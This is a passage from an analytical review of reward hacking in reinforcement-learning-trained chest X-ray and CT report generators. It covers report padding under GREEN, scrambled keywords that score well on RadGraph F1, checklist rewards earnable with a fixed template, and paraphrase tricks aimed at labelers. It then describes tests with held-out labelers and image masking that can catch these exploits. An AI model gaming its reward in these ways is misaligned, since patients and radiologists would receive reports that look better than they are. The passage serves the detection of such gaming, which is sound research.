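The training pairs may also explain the growth. In the pairs chosen with GREEN, preferred reports averaged 56.3 words and rejected ones 52.7, and earlier work found that DPO amplifies small length preferences like this. But the length difference can't fully explain the growth. When Hein and colleagues chose pairs with the text-similarity score BERTScore, the preferred reports were also longer (by 5.8%, compared with 6.9% for GREEN), yet the team saw no trade-off between length and score.

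Results for the newer model CheXagent-2 support the same conclusion. Its preferred reports were 19% longer than the rejected ones, a much bigger gap, but DPO lengthened its output only from 46.8 words to 60.9. Before DPO, its reports were shorter than the radiologists', so much of the added text may have been findings it used to leave out.

### Controlling for length

Hein and colleagues proposed a simple correction:

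$$\text{LC-GREEN}=\frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(v,1)},$$

where $v$ is the number of words in the generated report divided by the number in the reference report. A report of 140 words with a 58-word reference has its score divided by 2.4. A report no longer than its reference loses nothing.

They used this score only to choose among versions they had already trained, because building new training pairs with it would have taken too much computing time. This selection alone cut the average report length under DPO from 140.2 words to 68.7. The versions differ in settings such as how closely DPO holds the model to its starting point, so the same GREEN preferences can produce heavy padding or very little.

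The correction did not remove all of the extra length. On MIMIC-CXR, the DPO version selected with it improved on the original model by 30.6% in GREEN but only 20.5% in LC-GREEN, which penalizes length. On reports from Stanford, the gains were 29.9% and 9.7%, so the penalty erased about two thirds of the apparent improvement there.

LC-GREEN penalises a report for being longer than the radiologist's, whether or not it repeats itself. A model that writes half as much as the radiologist can therefore repeat every sentence once without penalty. A correct and informative 30-word report loses half its score if the radiologist summed up a normal study in 15 words. Counting repeated statements directly would avoid both problems, but it would require a program that recognises paraphrases.

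Some repetition remained in the selected versions. For one normal X-ray, CheXagent-2 after DPO stated that there was no pneumothorax or effusion, described the heart, and then ruled out both again with the words "There is no evidence of". However, it did not repeat the original model's false report of an opacity in the right lung. The new report was both more accurate and more repetitive, so repetition alone would be a poor reason to reject the model.

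Repetition also occurs with rewards other than GREEN. In *Longitudinal Data and a Semantic Similarity Reward for Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Nicolson, Dowling and colleagues (2023) used a reward that measures how similar the generated and reference reports are in the internal representation of CXR-BERT, a language model for radiology text. Repetitions increased moderately in some training runs. The researchers don't give counts, but they think the repetitions helped lower the model's BERTScore.

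Repeating a sentence verbatim doesn't raise a label score, because the labeler merges all mentions of a condition into one label, but paraphrasing it can. If a rule-based labeler recognizes each of two phrasings of the same finding 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will recognize at least one of them 96% of the time. A model that has learned which wordings are unreliable could therefore gain by describing an effusion twice in different terms, and the label score would not penalize the redundancy.

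### Scrambled keywords and RadGraph F1

A more extreme way to get a high score from a scoring program is to stop writing in sentences. *REVA-PO* gives an example in which the reference report describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart size and intact bones. One candidate report conveys all of this in ordinary sentences. The other begins "lungs lungs clear clear" and continues similarly, with "no" and "effusion" in no sensible order.

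| Candidate | RadGraph F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and correct | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Scrambled keywords | 0.750 | 0.029 |

The scrambled version scores higher on RadGraph F1 because the metric is based on matching entities and relations, and this version reuses the reference's words. The readable version uses "cardiac silhouette" instead of the reference's "heart size", and "osseous abnormalities" instead of "bony structures". BLEU, which compares sequences of neighbouring words, gives the readable version the higher score.

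The paper presents the two texts only as candidates and doesn't state whether a trained model or the researchers wrote them. The example shows that the score has a flaw, but not that training exploits it. The training results in the same paper suggest that it didn't. The model that *REVA-PO* trained on RadGraph F1 had a BLEU-4 of 0.123, compared with 0.118 before reinforcement learning, and its CheXpert F1 rose from 0.474 to 0.480. It gained less than a model trained on BLEU-4. But BLEU-4 depends on matching runs of four words, so it would have fallen sharply if the model had begun to write scrambled keywords for many patients. Gundersen and colleagues did see damage under a RadGraph reward, but it took the form of very short reports.

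The KL penalty probably helps against text like "lungs lungs clear clear". A starting model fine-tuned on real reports gives such text a tiny probability, so drifting towards it brings a large penalty. The penalty doesn't protect against templates in this way, because the starting model already gives a stock normal report a high probability.

Subtler exploits of RadGraph F1 would cost little under the penalty. Nicolson and colleagues scored variants of one sentence, which describes a worrying opacity in the lower lobe of the right lung, possibly due to pneumonia:

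| Change to the sentence | RadGraph reward | CXR-BERT reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Wrong lobe | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Tuberculosis instead of pneumonia | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| No location | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Under the RadGraph reward, a wrong diagnosis in the radiologist's phrasing scores higher than a correct one in different words. Both rewards also score a report higher for naming the wrong lobe than for naming none. A model that can't tell where an opacity lies would therefore do best to name a location anyway, and a readability check wouldn't flag the fluent, ordinary prose that results. These scores come from a single sentence, so the exact values mean little. RadGraph favors the wrong lobe because "right middle lobe" still shares two of its three words with "right lower lobe", while leaving the location out loses all three.

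### Paying for headings and anatomical terms

Some developers write the word list into the reward on purpose. Adewuyi, Obayi and colleagues (2026), in *DobicVLM*, wanted a reward that clinicians could inspect, and built one from four simple rules:

| Component | Weight | How a report earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 0.30 | The headings Indication, Comparison, Findings and Impression are correct |
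| Anatomy checklist | 0.30 | Share of listed terms present, such as "cardiac silhouette" and "lung fields" |
| Length | 0.05 | Between 80 and 450 units, with a gradual penalty outside that range |
| Impression | 0.35 | ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, against the radiologist's impression |

Only the last component depends on the patient. A fixed text with the right headings, every listed term and a suitable length scores 0.65 for any X-ray, including a blank one. A report gets checklist credit for mentioning the angle between the ribs and the diaphragm, whether it calls the angle sharp or blunted.

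If the fixed text ends with a stock impression whose average overlap with the radiologists' impressions is 0.2, it earns 0.65 + 0.07 = 0.72. A report that uses every listed term and has a much better impression, with an overlap of 0.6, earns only 0.56 if it omits one of the four headings, because the structure component is all or nothing.

GRPO limits this harm because it compares reports for the same image. Once every sampled report has the headings, the terms and the right length, they all receive the same 0.65, which drops out of the advantage and leaves only the impression to affect training. The fixed components would do most harm early in training, or if the model never learned to satisfy them reliably. Even after the model learns to satisfy them, the reward depends on the findings section only through the presence of the listed words, so the model could describe a large effusion there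 as a clear lung without losing any reward.

Adewuyi and colleagues started with MedGemma-4B, an open medical model from Google. They fine-tuned it on about 1,000 reports from one health facility, then applied GRPO. Four Nigerian physicians, two of them radiologists, rated reports for 69 other cases without knowing which model had written them. The figures are acceptance rates.

| Criterion | Original MedGemma | After both stages |
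|---|---|---|
| Accurate impression | 26.3% | 27.2% |
| Medical terminology | 83.2% | 86.5% |
| No invented findings | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Completeness | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| Appropriate referral | 48.3% | 30.9% |

With 69 cases, most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The drop in referrals is harder to attribute to chance, and it is consistent with the reward, which has no heading or term for recommending follow-up. Nearly a third of the reward was for mentioning anatomical structures, yet the doctors did not rate the reports as more complete. Adewuyi and colleagues attribute the lower completeness to a deliberate preference for accuracy over exhaustiveness, but a checklist of anatomy rewards exhaustiveness.

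They suggest that "reward hacking" may account for the invented findings, but their experiment can't confirm it. They did not rate the model after supervised fine-tuning alone, so either training stage could have caused the changes. They also don't report how the components of the reward changed during training. A checklist score that rose while the completeness rating fell would have been good evidence of gaming.

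### Extra weight for the words CheXbert relies on

*Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* argues that giving every word the same advantage wastes most of the signal on phrases like "There is", and it gives more weight to words that influence CheXbert. The method first finds the conditions that are positive in the reference report. CheXbert then reads the generated report, and a program adds up CheXbert's raw scores for those conditions. For each word $t$ of report $i$, it calculates how strongly that sum responds to a small change in the word's numerical representation. Calling this sensitivity $s_{i,t}$, the word's advantage becomes

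$$A_{i,t}=A_i\,(1+s_{i,t}).$$

Training changes the probability of the words that CheXbert relied on by a larger step, raising it if the report scores above its group's average and lowering it if the report scores below.

This could make gaming easier, because the reward already favors phrases that CheXbert labels well and the weights concentrate learning on those phrases. The calculation also covers only the conditions in the reference, so words describing a false positive get little extra weight and the extra correction applies mainly to missed conditions.

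To validate the weights, the researchers masked the 10% of words with the highest weights in 10,000 sampled reports. CheXbert's labels changed in 32.7% of cases, compared with 16.4% when they masked random words. They take this as evidence that the method finds the words most responsible for clinical correctness. But the test uses CheXbert both to pick the words and to measure the effect of masking them, so it confirms only that CheXbert's labels depend on those words.

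The scores that played no part in the reward are more informative:

| Training data | Word weights | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Equal | 0.502 | 0.278 | 0.262 |
| 20%, chosen for diversity | From CheXbert | 0.516 | 0.258 | 0.231 |
| 100% | Equal | 0.507 | 0.261 | 0.246 |
| 100% | From CheXbert | 0.516 | 0.311 | 0.289 |

With a fifth of the data, the score used for training rose and both others fell, as they would under a Goodhart effect. But the CheXbert weights don't appear to have caused the decline, because all three scores rose with the full dataset, where only the weights differed. The selection of images is the more likely cause. With the smaller dataset, the version with CheXbert weights also trained on images chosen because the model's sampled reports disagreed about the labels. Recall rose from 0.549 to 0.614 with the smaller dataset, as one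 would expect if the weights mainly corrected misses, but stayed at 0.576 with the full one.

Both versions with CheXbert weights have a CheXbert F1 of 0.516, but their GREEN scores differ by 0.053 and their RadGraph F1 scores by 0.058. A developer who looked only at CheXbert F1 would have considered them equally good and might have chosen the cheaper one.

Tying the weights to the labeler also brought little benefit. The paper tested an alternative that computes weights without CheXbert, giving more weight to words that are distinctive among the reports sampled for one image. A stock phrase found in every sampled report gets no extra weight. With the full data, this alternative reached a CheXbert F1 of 0.511, only 0.005 lower than the labeler-based weights.

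The paper gives no GREEN or RadGraph F1 for the model before reinforcement learning, so it's unclear whether the reward improved or damaged the reports by those measures. BLEU-4 was 0.094 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.046 in a version whose only reward was CheXbert F1. Adding a word-overlap reward in a later phase brought it back to 0.097. The halved BLEU-4 means the model had moved well away from the radiologists' phrasing, although its labels matched theirs better than before. It may have found other correct ways to describe the same findings, or it may have moved towards a bare list of diagnoses, which a label score doesn't discourage. CheXpert, for instance, counts an unqualified mention as positive, so "effusion, atelectasis, edema" would get the same labels as a careful paragraph about all three.

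## Checking the gain with a labeler the model was not trained on

When a label score rises during reinforcement learning, the reports may describe the images better, or their wording may suit the labeler better. A second labeler that was not used in training can help distinguish the two. Its score should also rise if the model has learned to detect more effusions, but not if the model has learned a phrase that only the first labeler counts as an effusion.

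### Finding the point where the scores part

The test is to save copies of the model during training, have each copy write reports for the same patients, and plot the training reward and the held-out score against the training step. In the classic experiments on over-optimisation, the true reward rose and then fell while the training reward kept rising.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, logged both curves on a task with known answers. They used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form. Its outputs grew until they hit the length limit, which may have cut off the answer line.

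Their divergence measure is the correlation between the two rewards over a moving window of recent outputs:

$$D_t=\text{corr}\big(\{r_{\text{proxy}}(y_s)\}_{s=t-W}^{t},\ \{r_{\text{true}}(y_s)\}_{s=t-W}^{t}\big).$$

Here $y_s$ is the output at point $s$ in training, $r_{\text{proxy}}$ is the reward used for training, $r_{\text{true}}$ is the held-out reward, and $W$ is the window length, 128 in their study. A value near 1 means outputs with a higher training reward also tend to be better, while a value near 0 means the training reward no longer separates good outputs from bad ones. The legal model finished near 0, at −0.020.

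An invented example with four reports at each stage shows how this would work in radiology, with a label score as the reward and GREEN as the check:

| Stage | Label score | GREEN | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Late | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.0 |

The average label score has risen from 0.50 to 0.75, while the average GREEN score is still 0.25. If the late GREEN scores had instead been 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, the correlation would again be zero, but the average would have risen to 0.45. That would be the benign kind of Goodhart effect, in which the measure stops being informative although the reports have improved. We therefore need to read the correlation together with the averages.

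The final correlation also needs to be compared with a starting value. In the legal study, the correlation stayed near zero during training, so the reward was probably a poor measure from the beginning, and the final value doesn't show that optimisation destroyed an earlier correlation.

A window of recent radiology reports covers both easy and difficult images. If reports on normal X-rays score high on both measures and reports on complicated ones score low on both, the correlation will be high even when the measures disagree about which report is best for a given patient. GRPO learns only from that ranking within a group, so it would be better to calculate the correlation among reports sampled for the same image and then average over images.

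Sahoo and Shenk also propose a "regret gap", which estimates how much of the gain in training reward has no matching gain in the true reward:

$$RG_t=\big[\bar r_p(t)-\bar r_p(0)\big]-\alpha\big[\bar r_t(t)-\bar r_t(0)\big].$$

The bars mark smoothed averages of the training reward ($p$) and the true reward ($t$), and $\alpha$ converts the true reward to the training reward's scale, using their relationship over the first tenth of training. Suppose a label score has risen by 0.10 and GREEN by 0.02, and early in training the label score rose 1.5 times as fast as GREEN. The gap is then 0.10 − 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.07.

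This calculation assumes that the first tenth of training was healthy, but in the legal study, accuracy on a set of 84 questions fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45 of 476, within the period used for calibration. The size of the final gap, 1.097, is therefore hard to interpret, although the rewards had clearly separated.

Reports have no answer key like the one for these legal questions, so a held-out score has to stand in for the truth. Radiology papers also tend to compare finished models instead of tracking both the reward and the held-out score during training. Gundersen and colleagues plot the reward and report length during training, and Zhang and colleagues plot the reward, but both give GREEN only for finished models. Comparing finished models can show that a gain carried over to another score, but not whether that score was higher halfway through training.

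### A gain that carried over

The best evidence of a real gain comes from Gundersen and colleagues, who trained a radiology model with RadCliQ as the reward. The model's GREEN score, which was not part of the reward, rose from 29.1 to 32.7 while its reports became shorter. GREEN also rose in two general-purpose models that had no radiology fine-tuning, from 21.9 to 25.8 in one and from 18.5 to 24.7 in a version that reasons before it writes.

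Their comparison of four rewards also serves as a held-out test for CheXbert. CheXbert micro F1 rose by 8.0 points under RadCliQ, which draws on CheXbert's internal representations, and by 7.5 points under BERTScore and 7.0 under GLEU, which don't use CheXbert. If the gain under RadCliQ had come mostly from exploiting quirks of CheXbert, it should have been much larger than the other two, but it was larger by at most one point.

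This result doesn't show that label rewards in general avoid Goodhart effects. Similarity between internal representations is a less direct target than agreement on labels, and the comparison has no run with CheXbert F1 as the reward. But the same check can detect a bad reward. Training on RadGraph F1 raised that score slightly but lowered GREEN by 5.6 points.

### GREEN and BERTScore, judged by CheXbert

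Hein and colleagues used either GREEN or BERTScore to choose the preferred report in each training pair, then scored the tuned models with CheXbert, which they had not used to choose reports. They explain that a gain in GREEN might be inflated after tuning on GREEN. The table gives the average of four CheXbert F1 scores out of 100, namely micro and macro F1 over all 14 labels and over five common conditions. The original CheXagent scored 47.9.

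| Training method | Pairs chosen by GREEN | Pairs chosen by BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.4 | 53.7 |
| LC-DPO | 48.1 | 53.0 |
| IPO | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 54.6 |
| ORPO | 51.5 | 53.1 |

BERTScore did better than GREEN with all five methods, although it measures general text similarity and GREEN was built to count clinical errors. Hein and colleagues call this unexpected and suggest over-optimisation of GREEN as "one possible explanation". For DPO, the 90% confidence intervals of the BERTScore and GREEN versions don't overlap. However, the intervals reflect only the choice of test reports, and each version was trained only once.

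Every version tuned on GREEN scored higher than the original model, though by less than expected. The table therefore doesn't show over-optimisation in the strict sense, in which the true reward falls.

Padding doesn't seem to be the reason either. Hein and colleagues used the length-controlled version of GREEN to choose among settings, and the chosen LC-DPO model wrote the shortest reports of the five models and had the lowest CheXbert average. Its GREEN score rose by 28.7%, but its CheXbert average rose by only 0.2 points and its macro F1 over 14 labels fell from 38.9 to 37.6. If over-optimisation is the cause, the model must have exploited something in GREEN besides length.

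A less worrying explanation is that the BERTScore pairs contained slightly more information about CheXbert's labels than the GREEN pairs did. Before any tuning, the preferred reports scored higher than the rejected ones on CheXbert micro F1, by 0.192 in the BERTScore pairs and 0.162 in the GREEN pairs. A model could therefore learn more about the labels from the BERTScore pairs without gaming any metric.

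That explanation does not easily account for the results with the newer CheXagent-2. Its BERTScore pairs had the same kind of advantage, but this time GREEN tuning did better, raising the average from 55.1 to 56.4, while BERTScore tuning left it almost unchanged at 55.0. Micro F1 over 14 labels was 59.7 for both, so the difference came from less common findings. BERTScore tuning cut the F1 for pneumonia from 0.284 to 0.066, while GREEN tuning raised it to 0.325. A developer who chose BERTScore based on the CheXagent results would have ended up with a model that rarely gets pneumonia right.

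An average gain can also hide a loss on a single finding. F1 for fracture fell in all 12 tuned models, although most of them improved on average. It fell from 0.240 to 0.118 in the worst version of CheXagent and from 0.330 to 0.255 in the worst version of CheXagent-2.

Hein and colleagues could probably narrow down the cause with models they already have. They trained models with DPO at three settings of the parameter that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. If GREEN tuning had gone too far, CheXbert scores should be lower for the models that drifted further, but Hein and colleagues report CheXbert scores only for the chosen versions.

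### When one part of a reward rises

Zhang and colleagues used the sum of three scores as the training reward: CheXbert micro F1, RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore, which matches medical entities by meaning instead of exact wording. They left out GREEN because it is slow and takes a lot of compute. The sum of the three scores on the MIMIC-CXR test set approximates each model's total reward. Their method, EditGRPO, corrects some sampled reports during training with sentences from the reference report. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation.

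| Training | CheXbert micro F1 | Total of the three | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.514 | 1.35 | 0.358 |
| Then GRPO | 0.478 | 1.32 | 0.350 |
| Then Dr. GRPO | 0.547 | 1.39 | 0.363 |
| Then EditGRPO | 0.559 | 1.41 | 0.383 |
| EditGRPO with the usual GRPO advantage | 0.547 | 1.36 | 0.350 |
| EditGRPO with paragraph-level edits | 0.535 | 1.32 | 0.311 |

With paragraph-level edits, the total reward ended lower than after supervised fine-tuning, because RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore fell. CheXbert rose by 0.021 while GREEN fell by 0.047, but this isn't a Goodhart effect, since that would require the total reward to rise without the reports improving.

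The total and GREEN have a correlation of about 0.83 across the six models, which is reassuring, though six is a small sample. The best EditGRPO model scored 0.024 higher in GREEN than the model trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. Reinforcement learning started from the second epoch of fine-tuning, while the comparison model had a third epoch, so this isn't quite a before-and-after comparison.

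In a smaller experiment on IU-Xray with only RaTEScore and RadGraph F1 in the reward, CheXbert macro F1 dropped from 5.3% to 3.6%. When Zhang and colleagues added CheXbert micro F1 to the reward, the macro score rose to 6.1%, while RadGraph F1, RaTEScore and GREEN each fell a little. They take this as support for a composite reward that includes the main target metric. That may well be a sensible way to train, but it meant that CheXbert, which had revealed the problem, was no longer an independent check.

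### How a score stops being held out

A metric stops being an independent check once it is added to the reward. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, a second phase of training that rewarded BLEU-2 gave a BLEU-4 score about twice as high as rewarding CheXbert F1 alone. BLEU-2 compares shorter word sequences but is otherwise similar to BLEU-4, so the higher score shows that the model can match the radiologists' phrasing when rewarded for it, but it isn't independent evidence that the reports read better.

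*RadAgent* (2026), a chest CT system that calls other programs as tools, has two label-like scores in its reward. One is the F1 computed with CT-RATE's report classifier, and the other is an F1 over abnormal findings that the language model Qwen3-30B extracts from each report. Rewarding both scores may make each harder to exploit, but neither labeler can then be used as an independent check on the result, and another Qwen model would be a doubtful substitute.

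Choosing among saved models by a metric also biases that metric's score for the chosen model. Suppose a developer has ten equally good models, and each measured score has an independent random error of 0.6 points, which is about what the confidence intervals in CheXalign imply for one model. The highest-scoring model will then appear, on average, about 0.9 points better than it is. Models scored on the same test reports share some of that error, so the real bias would be smaller. Still, stopping training where the held-out score peaks is a form of selection, so the final model needs to be checked with another metric.

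By these standards, several recent papers report an unused metric. For Gundersen and colleagues and for Zhang and colleagues, that metric is GREEN. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness* reports both GREEN and RadGraph F1 for models rewarded only with CheXbert F1, but it can't show a gain on either because it gives no scores from before reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues, who reward agreement on CheXbert and RadGraph, also report GREEN and the F1 of another labeler, SRR-BERT. SRR-BERT is particularly useful because its 55 labels cover findings that CheXbert's 14 leave out.

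A metric that was not optimized can also be too similar to the optimized one to serve as an independent check. In *SDR*, Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026) represent each sentence of a report as a vector and reward a small distance between the generated and reference sets of vectors. They also use such distances to choose among several finished reports, which improves BERTScore by 16.4% on average over choosing at random. BERTScore also compares vector representations of text, so this gain is weaker evidence of clinical accuracy than a gain on a labeler would be.

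Testing on another hospital's images can't replace testing with a new labeler, because a phrase that the original labeler overrates will raise the score on any dataset. *Astra* reports that GRPO improved clinical metrics on its own dataset and six others, with larger gains on data that differed from the training set. This suggests that the model hadn't merely adapted to one hospital's scans, but the labeler could still have overrated its reports.

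### Swapping the labeler on chest CT

*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* tested whether a result depended on one labeler. Its system, CLarGen, uses a separate detector to decide which findings are present, retrieves similar reports and has a language model write the text. With RadBERT as the labeler, CLarGen had a much higher macro F1 than CT-CHAT. The researchers then had three unrelated language models extract the same 18 labels from a set of validation reports. Each model labeled both the radiologists' reports and the generated ones, so every comparison used labels from a single model.

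| Labeler | CT-CHAT | CLarGen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadBERT | 0.206 | 0.493 | 0.287 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.222 | 0.509 | 0.287 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.218 | 0.498 | 0.280 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.172 | 0.495 | 0.323 |

CLarGen's advantage doesn't come from a peculiarity of RadBERT. On 60 of the radiologists' reports, RadBERT also agreed with each of the language models on 98.2% to 98.5% of labels. Most labels are negative, so high agreement is easy to reach, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still between 0.934 and 0.947.

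Sixty reports with 18 labels each give 1,080 decisions, so the labelers disagreed on fewer than 20. For a finding present in 7% of scans, though, the sample would contain only about four positive cases. The labelers could disagree on half of those and barely change the overall agreement rate.

Labelers that agree closely on radiologists' reports can still disagree on generated ones. The four labelers' scores for CLarGen were within 0.016 of one another, but their scores for CT-CHAT ranged from 0.172 to 0.222, a large spread for such low scores. CT-CHAT reports so few findings that a handful of ambiguous phrases could account for the spread.

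Reinforcement learning could make disagreement between labelers much worse. Suppose two labelers differ on only one phrase, which appears in 2% of radiologists' reports, so they agree completely on the other 98%. If one of them supplies the reward and labels the phrase in a way that raises the reward, training may make the phrase common. Once it appears in 40% of the generated reports, the labelers agree completely on only 60%, although neither labeler has changed.

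Neither CLarGen nor CT-CHAT was trained by reinforcement learning against a labeler, so the swap doesn't test for this. It would be more informative to swap labelers on reports that a model generated before and after training with a RadBERT reward. If the labelers agreed equally well on both sets, the model probably hadn't learned to exploit RadBERT's reading errors.

### Errors that two labelers share

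A second labeler can reveal the first one's error only if it labels the sentence differently. CheXbert is therefore a questionable check on a model trained with CheXpert as the reward, because CheXbert was itself first trained on CheXpert's labels. Later training on radiologists' labels corrected some of CheXpert's mistakes in CheXbert, but others may remain.

Suppose training raises a CheXpert score by 0.10, and 0.04 of that comes from phrases CheXpert mislabels. An independent labeler would show a gain of 0.06. A labeler that makes half of the same errors would show 0.08, hiding half of the false gain. To find out how many errors CheXpert and CheXbert share, radiologists would have to label a sample of generated reports and count how often both programs make the same mistake. GREEN is a better check on either of them because it was trained on GPT-4's annotations, although developers should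 report the length of the reports alongside the GREEN score.

Two labelers that share no errors can still reward the same bad strategy if their labels are scored with the same formula. In training, *OraPO* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to extract facts from each generated report and compare them with CheXpert's labels for the reference report. In the final evaluation, CheXpert labeled the generated reports. Macro F1 on Stanford reports still rose from 0.034 in the untrained model to 0.341, but recall was 0.832 and precision only 0.237. Averaged across labels, about three in four positive statements were wrong.

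Chen and colleagues defend the low precision as a deliberate choice, since a radiologist can delete a false alarm during review. Whether or not they are right, changing the labeler could not have exposed the low precision as a labeling error, because the model does assert the false findings and both labelers detect them. Precision and recall, given separately, show that the model over-reports findings, which F1 alone hides because it combines them into one number.

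All of these scores also rely on the same reference reports. In the chest CT swap, the four labelers were applied to the radiologists' reports, not to the scans. When a radiologist leaves out a visible finding, as Kobayashi and colleagues found was common with atelectasis, a generated report that correctly mentions it is marked as a false alarm under every accurate labeler. A model that learns to stop mentioning atelectasis in such cases will improve on the training reward and on every held-out score that uses the same references.

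## Checking the report against the image and against radiologists

A score that compares a generated report with a reference report can't show whether the model used the X-ray. Researchers can test this with little effort by scoring text written without the image, or by altering the image to see whether the report changes. They need radiologists to judge whether the report is correct.

### Scores that need no image

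Liu and colleagues trained a text generator on radiologists' reports without giving it any X-rays, then labeled its output with CheXpert. The table compares the generator's accuracy with that of their reward-trained model and two other baselines.

| Source of the report | MIMIC-CXR | Open-I |
|---|---|---|
| "No disease" for every patient | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Text generator without the image | 0.803 | 0.914 |
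| Copy of the report for the most similar training image | 0.818 | 0.911 |
| Model trained on the label reward | 0.868 | 0.917 |

On Open-I, the reward-trained model got 91.7% of labels right, only 0.3 percentage points more than a generator given no images. Just 5.4% of the disease labels there are positive, so a standard normal report gets nearly all of them right. On MIMIC-CXR, where 16.7% are positive, the model got 86.8% right, 4 points more than a baseline that always predicts "no disease". The MIMIC-CXR score is lower, but its larger margin over the baseline is much stronger evidence that the model uses the image.

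The baseline has to suit the formula. Silence earns nothing under F1, so the fair comparison is a fixed report that lists common abnormalities. Suppose a program reported support devices, lung opacity, an enlarged heart, atelectasis and effusion for all 69,031 cases in Liu and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR test data. Those five labels are positive 94,708 times, out of 137,480 positive labels in total, so the micro F1 would be

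$$\frac{2\times 94{,}708}{5\times 69{,}031+137{,}480}\approx 0.39 .$$

The model trained on the label reward had a micro F1 of 0.33 on the same data. Current systems score above 0.5 on MIMIC-CXR and probably exceed this baseline. But training on F1 rewards drift towards such a list, so researchers should report the list's score next to the model's.

If a model also receives the patient's previous report, it can score well by copying it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* by including a baseline that only copies the previous report. They trained their own model, UniRG-CXR, with GRPO on a mix of automatic scores. On the inverse of RadCliQ, where higher is better, copying scored 0.90 for patients on their fifth or later X-ray. GPT-5 scored 0.92 and MedGemma 0.94, very little better than copying,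 while UniRG-CXR scored 1.39. UniRG-CXR's reward included most of RadCliQ's components, so part of its lead may come from wording. Testing it with the correct earlier report but another patient's X-ray would show how much of its score depends on the image.

In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match the findings in two reports and count clinically significant errors. They tested 13 CT models and 10 chest X-ray models on seven public datasets. Most of the CT models made more significant errors than a fixed normal report that ignored the image, while several of the X-ray models made fewer.

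If the reference has five significant abnormalities, the normal template makes about five errors. A model that reports two of them correctly and adds three unsupported findings makes six errors, three omissions and three false findings. A model therefore makes more errors than the template whenever its unsupported findings outnumber its correct ones. Like an accuracy reward, this count treats a missed finding and a false alarm as equally harmful. A radiologist would have more significant errors to correct in such a model's draft, but the model isn't necessarily less useful than the template, which detects no disease at all.

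### Blanking, swapping and covering the image

A more direct test changes only the image. Researchers can replace the X-ray with a blank image, swap in another patient's X-ray, or cover the part that shows the disease. Swapping is the fairest test for a label score because the model still receives a real X-ray. If a model has a CheXbert F1 of 0.55 with the right images and 0.40 with shuffled ones, it could have scored 0.40 without using the patient's image.

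The best evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken a model's use of images comes from medical question answering. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes models trained with rewards for correct final answers. The version trained with images had the highest accuracy, 58.8%, and the lowest image sensitivity, 39.8%. On a set of pathology questions, a version trained on text alone did worse when given the correct image. Report writing may offer fewer ways to succeed without using the image, since a question often names the finding and a request for a report doesn't. But report-generating models can still exploit how common each finding is, and many also receive the reason for the examination.

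Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026), in *SHOVIR*, built a benchmark for report generation that covers one abnormality at a time. They started with two chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest-GR, in which boxes mark the abnormal regions, and added a CheXpert label to each box. A model first writes a report for the clean image and then for copies with some of the boxes covered. Comparing its findings across the copies separates two faults:

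- A direct shortcut occurs when the model still reports a finding after its visual evidence has gone.
- A contextual shortcut occurs when the model stops reporting a finding that is still visible, because the abnormalities around it have gone.

Ruffini and colleagues tested eight models and found that shortcut use varied substantially across models and datasets. The models that wrote the best reports on clean images did not necessarily rely most on the right region.

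Some of what the benchmark counts as a shortcut may be sound reasoning, because an effusion can leave signs outside its box and radiologists also use one abnormality to interpret another. The results also come from finished models, so they don't show what a reward contributed. Running the same test before and after reinforcement learning would show that. If direct shortcuts became more common while the label score rose, part of the gain would have come from guessing.

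Masking tests need a control, because a model may write a different report the second time even if nothing has changed. *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) divided each chest CT into six portions from bottom to top, masked one at a time, and counted how often a correctly reported finding disappeared. Masking the third portion removed 39.5% of the reports of an enlarged heart, while a second reading of the unchanged scan, as a control, removed 0.4%. Reports of hernias disappeared mostly when the lower portions were masked. Both results are expected if the model bases each finding on the right part of the scan. Masking an equally large healthy area would be a useful second control, since an unnatural patch can itself affect the model's output.

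Asking a model for its evidence is a weaker test, because the evidence is also generated text and can be false along with the finding. Vosoughi and colleagues instructed their model to mark a finding as present only if it could name a visible sign, such as a blunted angle between the ribs and the diaphragm, but the model could generate a false sign to support a false finding.

*RadRef* (2026) uses a second vision model to check the report against the image. A program extracts every finding the report asserts or denies. For each finding, the vision model then answers two opposite questions, whether the finding is present and whether the image is free of it, which should expose a model that agrees with anything. The method also collects five unprompted descriptions of the image, which might reveal findings that the report leaves out. Because it uses no reference report, the method avoids the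 problem of incomplete ones, but its result depends on how accurately the vision model reads the X-ray.

### Radiologists' verdicts on reward-trained models

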